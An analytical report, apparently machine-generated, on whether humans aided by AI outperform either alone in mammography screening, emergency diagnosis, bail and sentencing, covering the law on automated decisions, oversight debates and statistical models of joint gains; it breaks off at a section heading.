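# Human-AI complementarity in medical diagnosis, bail and recidivism decisions, and how to test it

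## The decisions at issue and what complementarity means

Human-AI complementarity means that a person deciding with the help of an AI system does better than either the person or the system would alone. The hope for it is decades old. Ledley and Lusted proposed hard diagnostic cases as a test for medical computing in 1959, and Licklider wrote about a symbiosis of people and machines a year later. The hope is also fairly plausible. Doctors and judges see things that aren't in any database, software applies the same rule all day, and Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues argue in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) that the two typically make different mistakes. If each caught some of the other's mistakes, the pair would do better than either alone. Whether that happens has to be tested, and the answer matters most where a wrong decision can damage someone's health or take away their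 liberty.

### Three decisions

In Sweden, two radiologists ordinarily read each routine mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports a trial called MASAI in which software read the images first for half of almost 106,000 women. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas, but they made the final reading. If they recall a healthy woman, she may suffer anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If they clear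 a woman who has cancer, the tumour grows until it causes symptoms or the next screening round finds it.

Diagnosis can also start from a written history. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 79 emergency cases at a Boston hospital. For each case, the model wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings. In ordinary care, a doctor decides how to act on such a list. TechSpot describes one patient from the research who arrived with a clot in the lung, improved on treatment and then got worse, so the doctors suspected the drug was failing. If such a suspicion is wrong, the patient changes drugs unnecessarily while the real problem goes untreated.

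The bail case comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied first court appearances. The judge chooses between a signature bond, which asks for no money up front, and cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit with the court before going free. At some hearings the judge also receives the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US risk score built from age and criminal history. It grades the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a fixed formula turns the grades into a recommendation of bond or cash. The judge is free to ignore it. One error is to demand cash from someone who would have come back and stayed out of trouble, and who may now sit in jail for want of the money. The opposite error is a signature bond for someone who then commits a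 crime, and there the cost falls on a stranger. (Cash bail and detention are not quite the same thing. Some defendants pay and walk out, while others with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority has asked the jail to hold them.)

Judges also use forecasts of reoffending later in a criminal case, when they decide a sentence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the risk tools that courts use, including one that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003. This tool recommends diverting low-risk people from prison, and the judge decides whether to follow the recommendation. Pennsylvania's parole board uses a separate forecast when it considers early release. An error in these decisions means more prison for someone who would not have reoffended, or freedom for someone who goes on to hurt somebody. But sentences are also meant to punish and deter, so a judge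 who imprisons a low-risk offender for a serious crime may not have made a forecasting error. This makes sentencing decisions harder to evaluate than diagnoses, and harder than bail decisions in places where judges may legally consider only the risks of flight and rearrest.

### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

An evaluation compares three ways of making the same decisions. In *human alone*, the radiologist or judge decides unaided. In *AI alone*, the system's output becomes the decision, so that, for instance, cash bail is set whenever the formula recommends it. In *human with AI*, the person decides after seeing that output. The Dane County court does not set bail by the formula alone, but AI alone can still be included in the comparison because anyone with the file can work out what the formula would have recommended.

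*Complementarity* holds when human with AI does better than the better of the other two, on a stated measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of loss, the error that each way of deciding runs up over a set of cases:

L(human with AI) < min { L(human alone), L(AI alone) }

*Augmentation* asks for less, only that human with AI do better than human alone.

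Suppose the human alone gets 75% of cases right, the AI alone 80%, and the human with AI 78%. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the AI makes the human three points more accurate, but the two together are still two points less accurate than the AI alone. Some real experiments show complementarity and others don't. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who call complementarity "synergy", describe one research team that ran the same experimental design on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, so there was no complementarity. There was complementarity in classifying pictures of birds, where the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%.

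Augmentation is still worth measuring. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out AI alone. In the invented example, the AI's 80% is then unavailable and the choice is between 75% and 78%. Where the AI could decide by itself, a study that never reports the AI's own score omits the most awkward comparison, and Hemmer and colleagues note that studies often do this. The emergency-room study compared o1 alone with physicians alone. At triage, o1 named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for two physicians; Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives 67% and 55% for the published version. No physician in that comparison worked with the model, so it cannot show whether the two are complementary.

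Complementarity requires only that a human and a machine decide better together than either does alone, so, as Ferrario and colleagues observe, two very poor decision-makers can achieve it. A pair that is right 50% of the time qualifies if the human alone is right 40% of the time and the machine 45%, but that is too inaccurate for reading mammograms. The test also ignores the time and effort that collaboration takes, and results can improve across all patients while getting worse for some group of them.

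### Errors and what they cost

With some simplification, each of these decisions is about whether to act against a risk. A *false positive* is acting against a risk that would not have materialised, such as a needless recall or cash bail for someone harmless. A *false negative* is failing to act against a risk that does materialise. Diagnosis from a history fits less neatly, since naming the wrong disease is a false positive for that disease and a false negative for the true one. The *base rate* is the share of cases with the bad outcome, and when it is low, accuracy becomes a misleading measure.

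Accuracy can be a misleading measure in cancer screening. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using standard double reading without AI found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, according to trial reports cited by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Gommers and colleagues report that another 1.76 per 1,000 came to light after the screening. If those count as missed, although some will have grown after the scan, about 7 women in 1,000 had a cancer to find. A policy of sending everyone home without looking at the images would find none of these cancers, yet it would be right about 99.3% of the time. The radiologists wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the healthy women, roughly 15 in 1,000. Counting both these false alarms and the missed cancers as errors, they were right about 98.3% of the time.

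The trouble is that accuracy charges the same price for both errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the prices differ. They fix the cost of a false negative at 1, call the cost of a false positive ℓ, and score each way of deciding by its share of false negatives plus ℓ times its share of false positives. The choice of ℓ can decide whether complementarity exists. Here is the earlier example again, spread over 1,000 cases with an invented split of the errors:

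| | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Loss at ℓ = 1 | Loss at ℓ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75% | 200 | 50 | 250 | 150 |
| AI alone | 80% | 60 | 140 | 200 | 170 |
| Human with AI | 78% | 180 | 40 | 220 | 130 |

For the same decisions, the AI alone is best if the two errors are equally bad, but the human with AI is best, and so there is complementarity, if a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive. The result changes at ℓ = 5/6, so even a mild preference for avoiding false negatives is enough to produce complementarity.

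No dataset contains the right value of ℓ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe strict and lenient judges as differing partly over which error they would rather make, which is a disagreement about values. Setting the threshold for any tool that turns a score into a flag involves the same choice. The software in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* rated mammograms from 0 to 100 and used 40 as the threshold for flagging them. That threshold had been chosen in an earlier study to match the average radiologist's rate of correctly clearing healthy women. A lower threshold would catch more cancers but also flag more healthy women.

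Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. The AUC is useful information about a tool, but it cannot show whether the decisions are good, because a court still has to choose a threshold. It also cannot be compared with the performance of a judge who answers only yes or no, because that judge has no AUC.

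Even errors of the same kind can differ in how much harm they do. In a separate set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included, because simple accuracy doesn't reflect how severe a disease is. Brodeur also told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might get the top diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

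Scoring decisions requires *ground truth*, the fact that makes a decision right or wrong. In screening, diagnostic work-up and two years of follow-up come close to supplying it. For the emergency records, Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians grade each list without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written it. Ground truth is harder to get in the courts. Studies of reoffending use rearrests or convictions to measure crime, but much crime goes unreported, and the number of arrests depends on how heavily a place is policed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in missed court dates. A poor substitute for ground truth can do harm. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital tool that predicted what patients would cost instead of how much care they needed, which contributed to worse decisions for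 black patients than for white ones. And when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what would have happened if that person had been released, a problem called selective labels.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does severe, irreversible harm to someone who did not choose the risk. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people a year in the United States. In bail decisions, a court cannot give back three weeks spent in jail or a job lost as a result, even if it refunds the bail money.

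The last condition is easy to overlook. Someone who trades shares on a bad algorithm's advice loses their own money. A woman who attends screening has agreed to the scan but had no say in the threshold at which the software flags it, and the victim of a crime by a released defendant had no part in the decision to release. The doctor or judge bears little of the harm from either error, which is one reason to be wary of evaluations that ask professionals whether they found a tool helpful.

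### Scores, image classifiers and language models

The evidence covers three kinds of system that are all called "AI" but have little else in common. Most courtroom tools are simple risk scores. The PSA gives a weight to each of nine facts about age and criminal record and adds them up, which a clerk could do on paper. The weights appear to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers for easier scoring. The Level of Service Inventory (LSI-R), which is widely used in sentencing and probation, dates from the 1990s. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal risk tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

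An image classifier learns from many labelled images which patterns are associated with disease, then gives each new image a score. Transpara, the MASAI software, is an image classifier. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, which detects small local patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. It works from the pixels and may detect what a tired radiologist misses, but a radiologist can also use the patient's history and symptoms.

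A large language model takes in text and produces text. It can use much the same notes as the physician, its answers are not limited to a fixed list, and it can give reasons for its conclusion, whether good or bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested one in place of the bail judge.

A finding about one kind of system may not apply to another. Sánchez concludes that AI help improved clinicians' performance in detection tasks such as screening but not in open-ended diagnostic reasoning, where the review included only one randomised trial, on written cases. Language models also change quickly, whereas a weighted sum of nine facts stays the same until someone revises it. On five written cases about managing patients, Brodeur and colleagues report a median score of 42% for GPT-4 and 86% for the later o1-preview. A study of doctors working with GPT-4 therefore compared them with an AI-alone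 score that doubled with a later model.

An evaluator therefore has to test whether a human with AI does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The test should address a particular system and kind of case, measure an outcome that matters, and state openly how serious each kind of error is. Where the AI may not decide alone, the practical comparison is between the human with AI and the human alone. Whether it may depends on the law, so the report covers the law first. It then discusses where a joint gain could arise and how to combine the two judgements to achieve it. After that, it covers the obstacles to testing, which include limits on what researchers may do to patients and defendants and the difficulty of judging decisions when some outcomes stay hidden. Finally, it reviews evidence from judges, trials with real patients, clinicians working on recorded cases, and low-stakes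 substitute tasks, and considers how much that evidence supports.

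## Where the law requires a human to decide

The law requires a human to decide in only some medical and court settings, though writers on the subject often assume it does in all of them. Wisconsin does not let software sentence defendants by itself, and California does not let insurers refuse treatment on an AI's decision alone. But software has been diagnosing diabetic eye disease by itself in the United States since 2018. In most of medicine, no statute specifies who makes the final decision when a doctor and an AI disagree. Doctors stay in charge because of licensing rules, the threat of lawsuits and habit.

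### Bans on fully automated decisions

The broadest ban is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and interpreted "decision" broadly.

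A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind this, and it gave her the score and a rough outline of the method. It withheld the weights as a trade secret and said that the lenders made the decisions. The CJEU held that such a score is itself a decision when it plays a determining role, and the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view, nobody could have given OQ a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it didn't make and the bank generally didn't know how the score worked.

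So putting a person at the end of the process isn't enough if that person nearly always goes along with the machine. It is unclear how much disagreement would be enough, because the Court named no threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observes that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do. The Court's reasoning also depended on an outside company holding the formula, so it may not apply to software that a hospital runs itself.

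Under Article 22's exceptions, a solely automated decision is lawful if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Decisions based on health data also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European hospital would probably need one or the other before it let software alone clear mammograms.

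Directive 2016/680, rather than the GDPR, covers criminal proceedings. It bars solely automated decisions that harm a suspect or defendant, unless national law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. The directive alone would allow a country to legislate for software to set bail, but the European Convention on Human Rights would still be an obstacle, since it entitles an arrested person to appear promptly before a judge or another officer with judicial power.

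Britain has replaced Article 22 with a new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, which permits more automation but keeps tight limits on decisions that use health data.

American states have passed narrower bans. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI to review whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change treatment on that ground. The software may still approve treatment, so the law requires a human only where a mistake would withhold care that the patient needs. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions there, but therapists may use it for paperwork and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve themselves.

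### Duties of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, which means accepting an AI's wrong output when their own judgement or the evidence would have led to the right answer. Another article requires the hospital or court that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these requirements obliges a person to approve each output. The safeguards have to suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so for some systems monitoring may be enough.

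The high-risk list includes systems that help judges to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. According to the Act's preamble, a human must still make the final decision in such cases, though a preamble isn't binding by itself. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and lawyers could argue about whether the PSA, a weighted sum of nine facts, does that. The status of medical devices with AI is clearer. They are high-risk unless the maker may certify them itself, an exception that Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes as narrow.

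These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, as National Law Review reports. For medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers cited delays, including late technical standards. The device industry had lobbied for an exemption and didn't get one, but a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, as Osborne Clarke explains.

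In Wisconsin, the duties come from a court ruling. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, and mentioned that he had been rated high-risk by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula, and that a score based on other people's behaviour denied him an individual sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not rely on one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what else supports the sentence. The report containing the score must include a warning that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some researchers have asked whether the tool rates minority offenders as high-risk too often. The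 US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it concerns sentencing, not bail.

A judge can easily comply with *Loomis* on paper, because the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record will nearly always support the sentence, however much weight the score really had. Loomis's own judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but a transcript can't confirm it. To find out how scores affect sentences, researchers have to compare cases in which judges saw a score with similar cases in which they didn't.

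### Licences, lawsuits and habit

Elsewhere, humans decide for reasons that have little to do with AI. European breast screening uses a second radiologist mainly because of screening guidelines, and the MASAI trial used only one reader for most women. US federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, but there is no general equivalent for the rest of diagnosis.

State licensing laws reserve the practice of medicine for licensed people. Legislators wrote them to keep out unqualified humans, but they also exclude software. Liability gives hospitals another major reason to keep a doctor involved. A doctor who follows a bad suggestion from software can be sued for it, while a hospital that lets software act alone may have no doctor to share the blame. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also authorises each product for a stated use, so a company with permission to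 sell an assistant for radiologists can't market it as their replacement.

These arrangements are easier to change than a constitutional right. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that most practitioners regard the lines between medical roles as "kind of sacred", but that his department redraws such lines all the time.

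### Where software already decides

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or retesting in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, found that the software caught 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 91% of the others. The FDA has since cleared rival products for the same use, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. These products test for only one disease, and a specialist still decides on treatment. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink obtained certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds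 nothing abnormal.

Utah has gone further by waiving its own rules to let AI renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA signalled it didn't plan to intervene. A 2024 state law lets officials agree not to enforce particular requirements against a company testing an AI service, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The first such agreement on prescriptions was a 12-month one with Doctronic, a start-up whose system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 drugs, none for pain management or ADHD, and that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug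 before the AI acts alone.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that a physician still reviewed every renewal in the first five months, so news reports of prescriptions without doctors were premature. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. AI alone would therefore have renewed a prescription that the physician wasn't yet ready to renew in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests (9% of 72%). These figures don't show whether the AI or the physician was right. They also don't show what the physicians would have decided unaided, because the physicians worked from information that the AI had gathered.

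Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In October it approved three more pilots. In one, the company Nolla uses AI to write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then spot-checks at least 10% each month. In another, Expect Fitness's software assigns diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor disorders and drafts exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first.

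### The case for keeping a human

Defenders of human decision-makers cite accountability as one of their main reasons. A doctor can lose a licence and a judge must sign the order, so an injured person knows whom to blame. This is harder to tell in Utah, where Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the Doctronic contract unclear about who is responsible for the AI's errors, TechTarget reports. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even though no clinician writes it. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that holds its system to the standard of a physician, which may get an injured patient compensated but doesn't give the patient anyone to blame.

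A second concern is what the state or a doctor owes to the person affected. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects the European ban with human dignity, because the ban protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue on democratic grounds that those who judge others should be open to judgment too, and should feel the weight of that when they decide. On this view, even a perfectly accurate machine shouldn't be a judge, because it can't stand trial.

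Doctors more often point to facts that the system lacks. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that if a patient mentioned a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription, a clinician would work out whether the drug was the cause. Loomis's demand for an individual sentence is partly the same argument, since a score can't reflect facts that its designers didn't include.

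A right to appeal is worth little unless someone with the power to change the decision is willing to listen.

These reasons don't all support the same rule. Appeal requires a human somewhere in the process, but not necessarily at the first decision, so software could decide most cases if a person reviewed the contested ones. The dignity argument, if it succeeds, rules out letting AI decide court cases alone, however well it performs. The argument from missing facts can be tested in a study, because if doctors and judges contribute what the system lacks, a human with AI should make fewer errors than AI alone.

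In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that human decisions can be as opaque and biased as machine decisions, and that people would often be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. He reads the experiments as showing that people mostly can't. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, following some of the bad and overriding some of the good, and explanations haven't reliably helped.

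If Green is right, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule. A government agency can buy a flawed tool and answer its critics by pointing to the human who has the final say. When the tool fails, a caseworker or judge who had little chance of noticing the error is blamed, while the vendor and the officials who chose the tool avoid blame. Green would require the agency, before adopting a tool, to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and approve or reject the proposal.

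One reply to Green is that catching errors is only part of a human's job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several other roles, including giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. They criticise lawmakers for requiring a human without saying which of these roles the human should fill. I think this answers Green in some settings but not in others. A judge who explains a sentence to a defendant does something valuable even if the judge is poor at spotting bad scores, but a woman with a tumour wants the radiologist to find it.

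This makes the reply stronger for courts than for screening.

Another reply is that oversight can be better designed. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes building checks on them into the system, much as democracies do with officials. The evidence is also less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. In the experiment Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the people who classified birds better than the AI must have known fairly well when to trust it. The failure with fake hotel reviews supports Green's demand for evidence about each use.

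### What may be deployed and what can only be estimated

An evaluator can compare all three ways of deciding on paper, but the law may not let anyone put all three into practice.

| Setting | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing in Wisconsin | Estimate only | Lawful if the judge gives reasons other than the score |
| Bail in Dane County | Estimate only | Lawful, and the judge may ignore the score |
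| Breast screening in the EU | Estimate only, unless an Article 22 exception applies and the device's certificate covers such use | Lawful, with AI Act oversight duties due in August 2028 |
| Diabetic eye screening in the US | Lawful with an authorised device | Lawful |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Lawful only under a temporary state waiver | Lawful |
| Refusal of treatment by a Californian insurer | Estimate only | Lawful if a qualified professional decides |

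The estimates are worth making even where the law doesn't allow AI to decide alone. If AI alone would have done better than a human with AI, the difference is the performance lost by keeping the human. Legislators may accept that loss for the sake of accountability, but they should know roughly how large it is. They may also change their minds, as Utah's did. AI was writing prescriptions there about two years after the state passed its waiver law.

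Researchers cannot always test humans deciding alone either. New Jersey requires pretrial staff to prepare a risk assessment for the judge, so a researcher there would need older cases or special permission to observe judges deciding without one. Testing may become somewhat easier in Europe, because the amendment to the EU's AI Act extends its provisions on testing in real-world conditions to products such as medical devices, subject to safeguards. The usual research-ethics rules still apply.

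In any jurisdiction, a study of people working with AI should record how often they depart from the AI's output. A doctor who never departs from it makes the same decisions the AI would make alone, and after SCHUFA a European court might classify them as decisions made by AI alone.

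## Where a joint gain comes from and how to combine the two judgements

Which AI outputs a doctor or judge rejects matters more than how often they reject them. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine an AI that gets seven of ten decisions right and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. If the person rejects the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If the person accepts the three wrong ones and rejects three correct ones, only four decisions are right. The case for human-AI teams is that people can tell reasonably well which recommendations to reject.

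### A thousand cases

Suppose a human and an AI judge the same 1,000 cases separately, with these invented results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 650 | 100 |
| Human wrong | 150 | 100 |

The AI alone scores 80% and the human alone 75%. *Opportunity* is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong, here 10%. *Override risk* is the share in which the human is wrong and the AI is right, here 15%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 90%, missing only the 100 cases that both get wrong. In general, a perfect chooser adds the smaller of the two shares to the better party's score, because that score already includes the larger one.

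Real people choose imperfectly. Suppose that people who see the AI's output correct it in 60 of the 100 cases in which only they were right, but wrongly override it in 45 of the 150 in which only the AI was right. The team gets 650 + 60 + 105 = 815 cases right, or 81.5%. This is complementarity, because the human alone scores 75% and the AI alone 80%. If people wrongly override the AI in 75 cases instead, the team scores 78.5%, which is better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. When the AI is more accurate than the human, complementarity depends on whether people correct the AI more often than they wrongly override it.

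Overriding at random fails this test. A person who tosses a coin at each disagreement corrects 50 errors but replaces 75 correct answers with wrong ones. To correct more errors than they introduce, people who disagree with the AI must be more than 1.5 times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. In the successful version of the example, they are twice as likely (60% against 30%).

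A better AI can improve the team's decisions and still end complementarity, because the team then has a higher score to beat. Suppose a new model scores 90% on 1,000 cases, so that both parties are right in 700 cases, only the AI in 200, only the human in 50 and neither in 50. When the two disagree, the same person still overrides 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, which now corrects 30 errors and spoils 60 good answers. The team scores 87%, which is better than with the old model but three points below the new model alone.

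These sums treat all errors as equally bad. If most of the human's corrections are tumours the AI missed, and most of the errors the human introduces are false alarms in healthy women, the human may be worth keeping even when the introduced errors outnumber the corrections.

### Different information and different skill

People and software make different errors partly because they have different information. A doctor can see that a patient looks exhausted, while software can draw on data from thousands of patients the doctor never met. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week and has just broken his leg. A formula based on his habits predicts another trip, but anyone who has seen the cast can tell he is unlikely to go. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, still use "broken leg" for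 the fairly uncommon cases in which a person catches an algorithm's error.

Two separate pieces of evidence can be much stronger together than either is alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After a flag from just one source, the patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

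People and AI can also differ in skill when they have the same information. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, gave people and image classifiers the same 4,800 visually noisy pictures of things like bears, boats and ovens. For some pictures, at most one of six people was right, while at least four of five classifiers were. For others, all six people were right and confident, but at most one classifier was right.

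How long a joint gain is likely to last depends partly on what the human contributed, so an evaluator who finds a gain should try to identify that contribution. If a doctor does better than the software only because of something the patient mentioned, the hospital could start recording that information and give it to the software. An advantage in skill may disappear with the next model.

### When the errors coincide

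If an AI is right 80% of the time and a human 75% of the time, the opportunity can be anywhere from zero to 20%. It is zero if the human also fails on every case the AI gets wrong, 15% if their errors are statistically independent, and 20% if they never fail on the same case. The 10% in the thousand-case example assumes that they share more errors than they would by chance, which seems realistic because some tumours are hard for anyone to see.

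Steyvers and colleagues estimated that the correlation between assessments of the same picture was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. A statistical model that combined one person's answer with one classifier's often did better than the same model applied to two people or to two classifiers, which their paper calls complementarity. This is not the usual test, but it resembles the choice a screening programme faces when it considers replacing one of two radiologists with software. The mixed pair sometimes did worse than two people when the classifier was AlexNet, which is relatively weak.

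Shared errors are a bigger problem when nobody knows how good the AI is, as with a newly released model. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a decision-maker who knows only that the AI's predictions carry at least some information. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the human's, a cautious rule for using the predictions is sure to improve on the human alone. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a worse human, in proportion to the correlation. In data on forecasting and social science, they found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated. Prompts such as one telling the model to look for factors that others may have missed weakened the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

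### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared information can also make the human's judgement worse. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and an X-ray shows a shadow that is six times as common in people who have it. The chance rises to 40%. An AI then reports that the disease is likely, based on the same shadow. If the doctor treats this as separate confirmation, they count the shadow twice and raise their estimate to 80%, although the AI has added no new evidence.

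Amin and colleagues model this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In their model the world contains many small clues, and the human and the AI each have some of them. The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human knows how reliable each source is but assumes that the two are independent. The expected squared error of the human with AI is then

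L(human with AI) = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ₀ is the amount of background information, τ_H the amount in the human's clues and τ_A the amount in the AI's. The term 1/T is the error the human would make if the sources were independent, and the other term is the extra error caused by the overlap. The human alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

Advice from the AI always helps if the human already has less than half of the AI's clues. Above half, advice from a weak AI does harm, because the double-counting of shared clues outweighs the little that is new. Suppose the background and the human's clues each contain one unit of information, and the human already has 60% of the AI's clues. The AI then makes the human's judgements worse if it has less than 0.4 units. Between 0.4 and about 1.2 units, the human with AI does best, and beyond that the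 AI does better alone. In this setting, once the human has 75% of the AI's clues, no AI produces a joint gain, however strong it is.

In the model, as the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than the human does with its advice, but only because the human never learns to allow for the overlap. A human who allowed for it correctly would always gain from the advice and would never be worth removing. The remedies are therefore to train people to recognise repeated evidence and to build systems that predict what people tend to miss instead of what they already know. The thresholds are hard to apply for now because Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in actual fields, such as medical diagnosis, to later work.

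### Seven clinical studies

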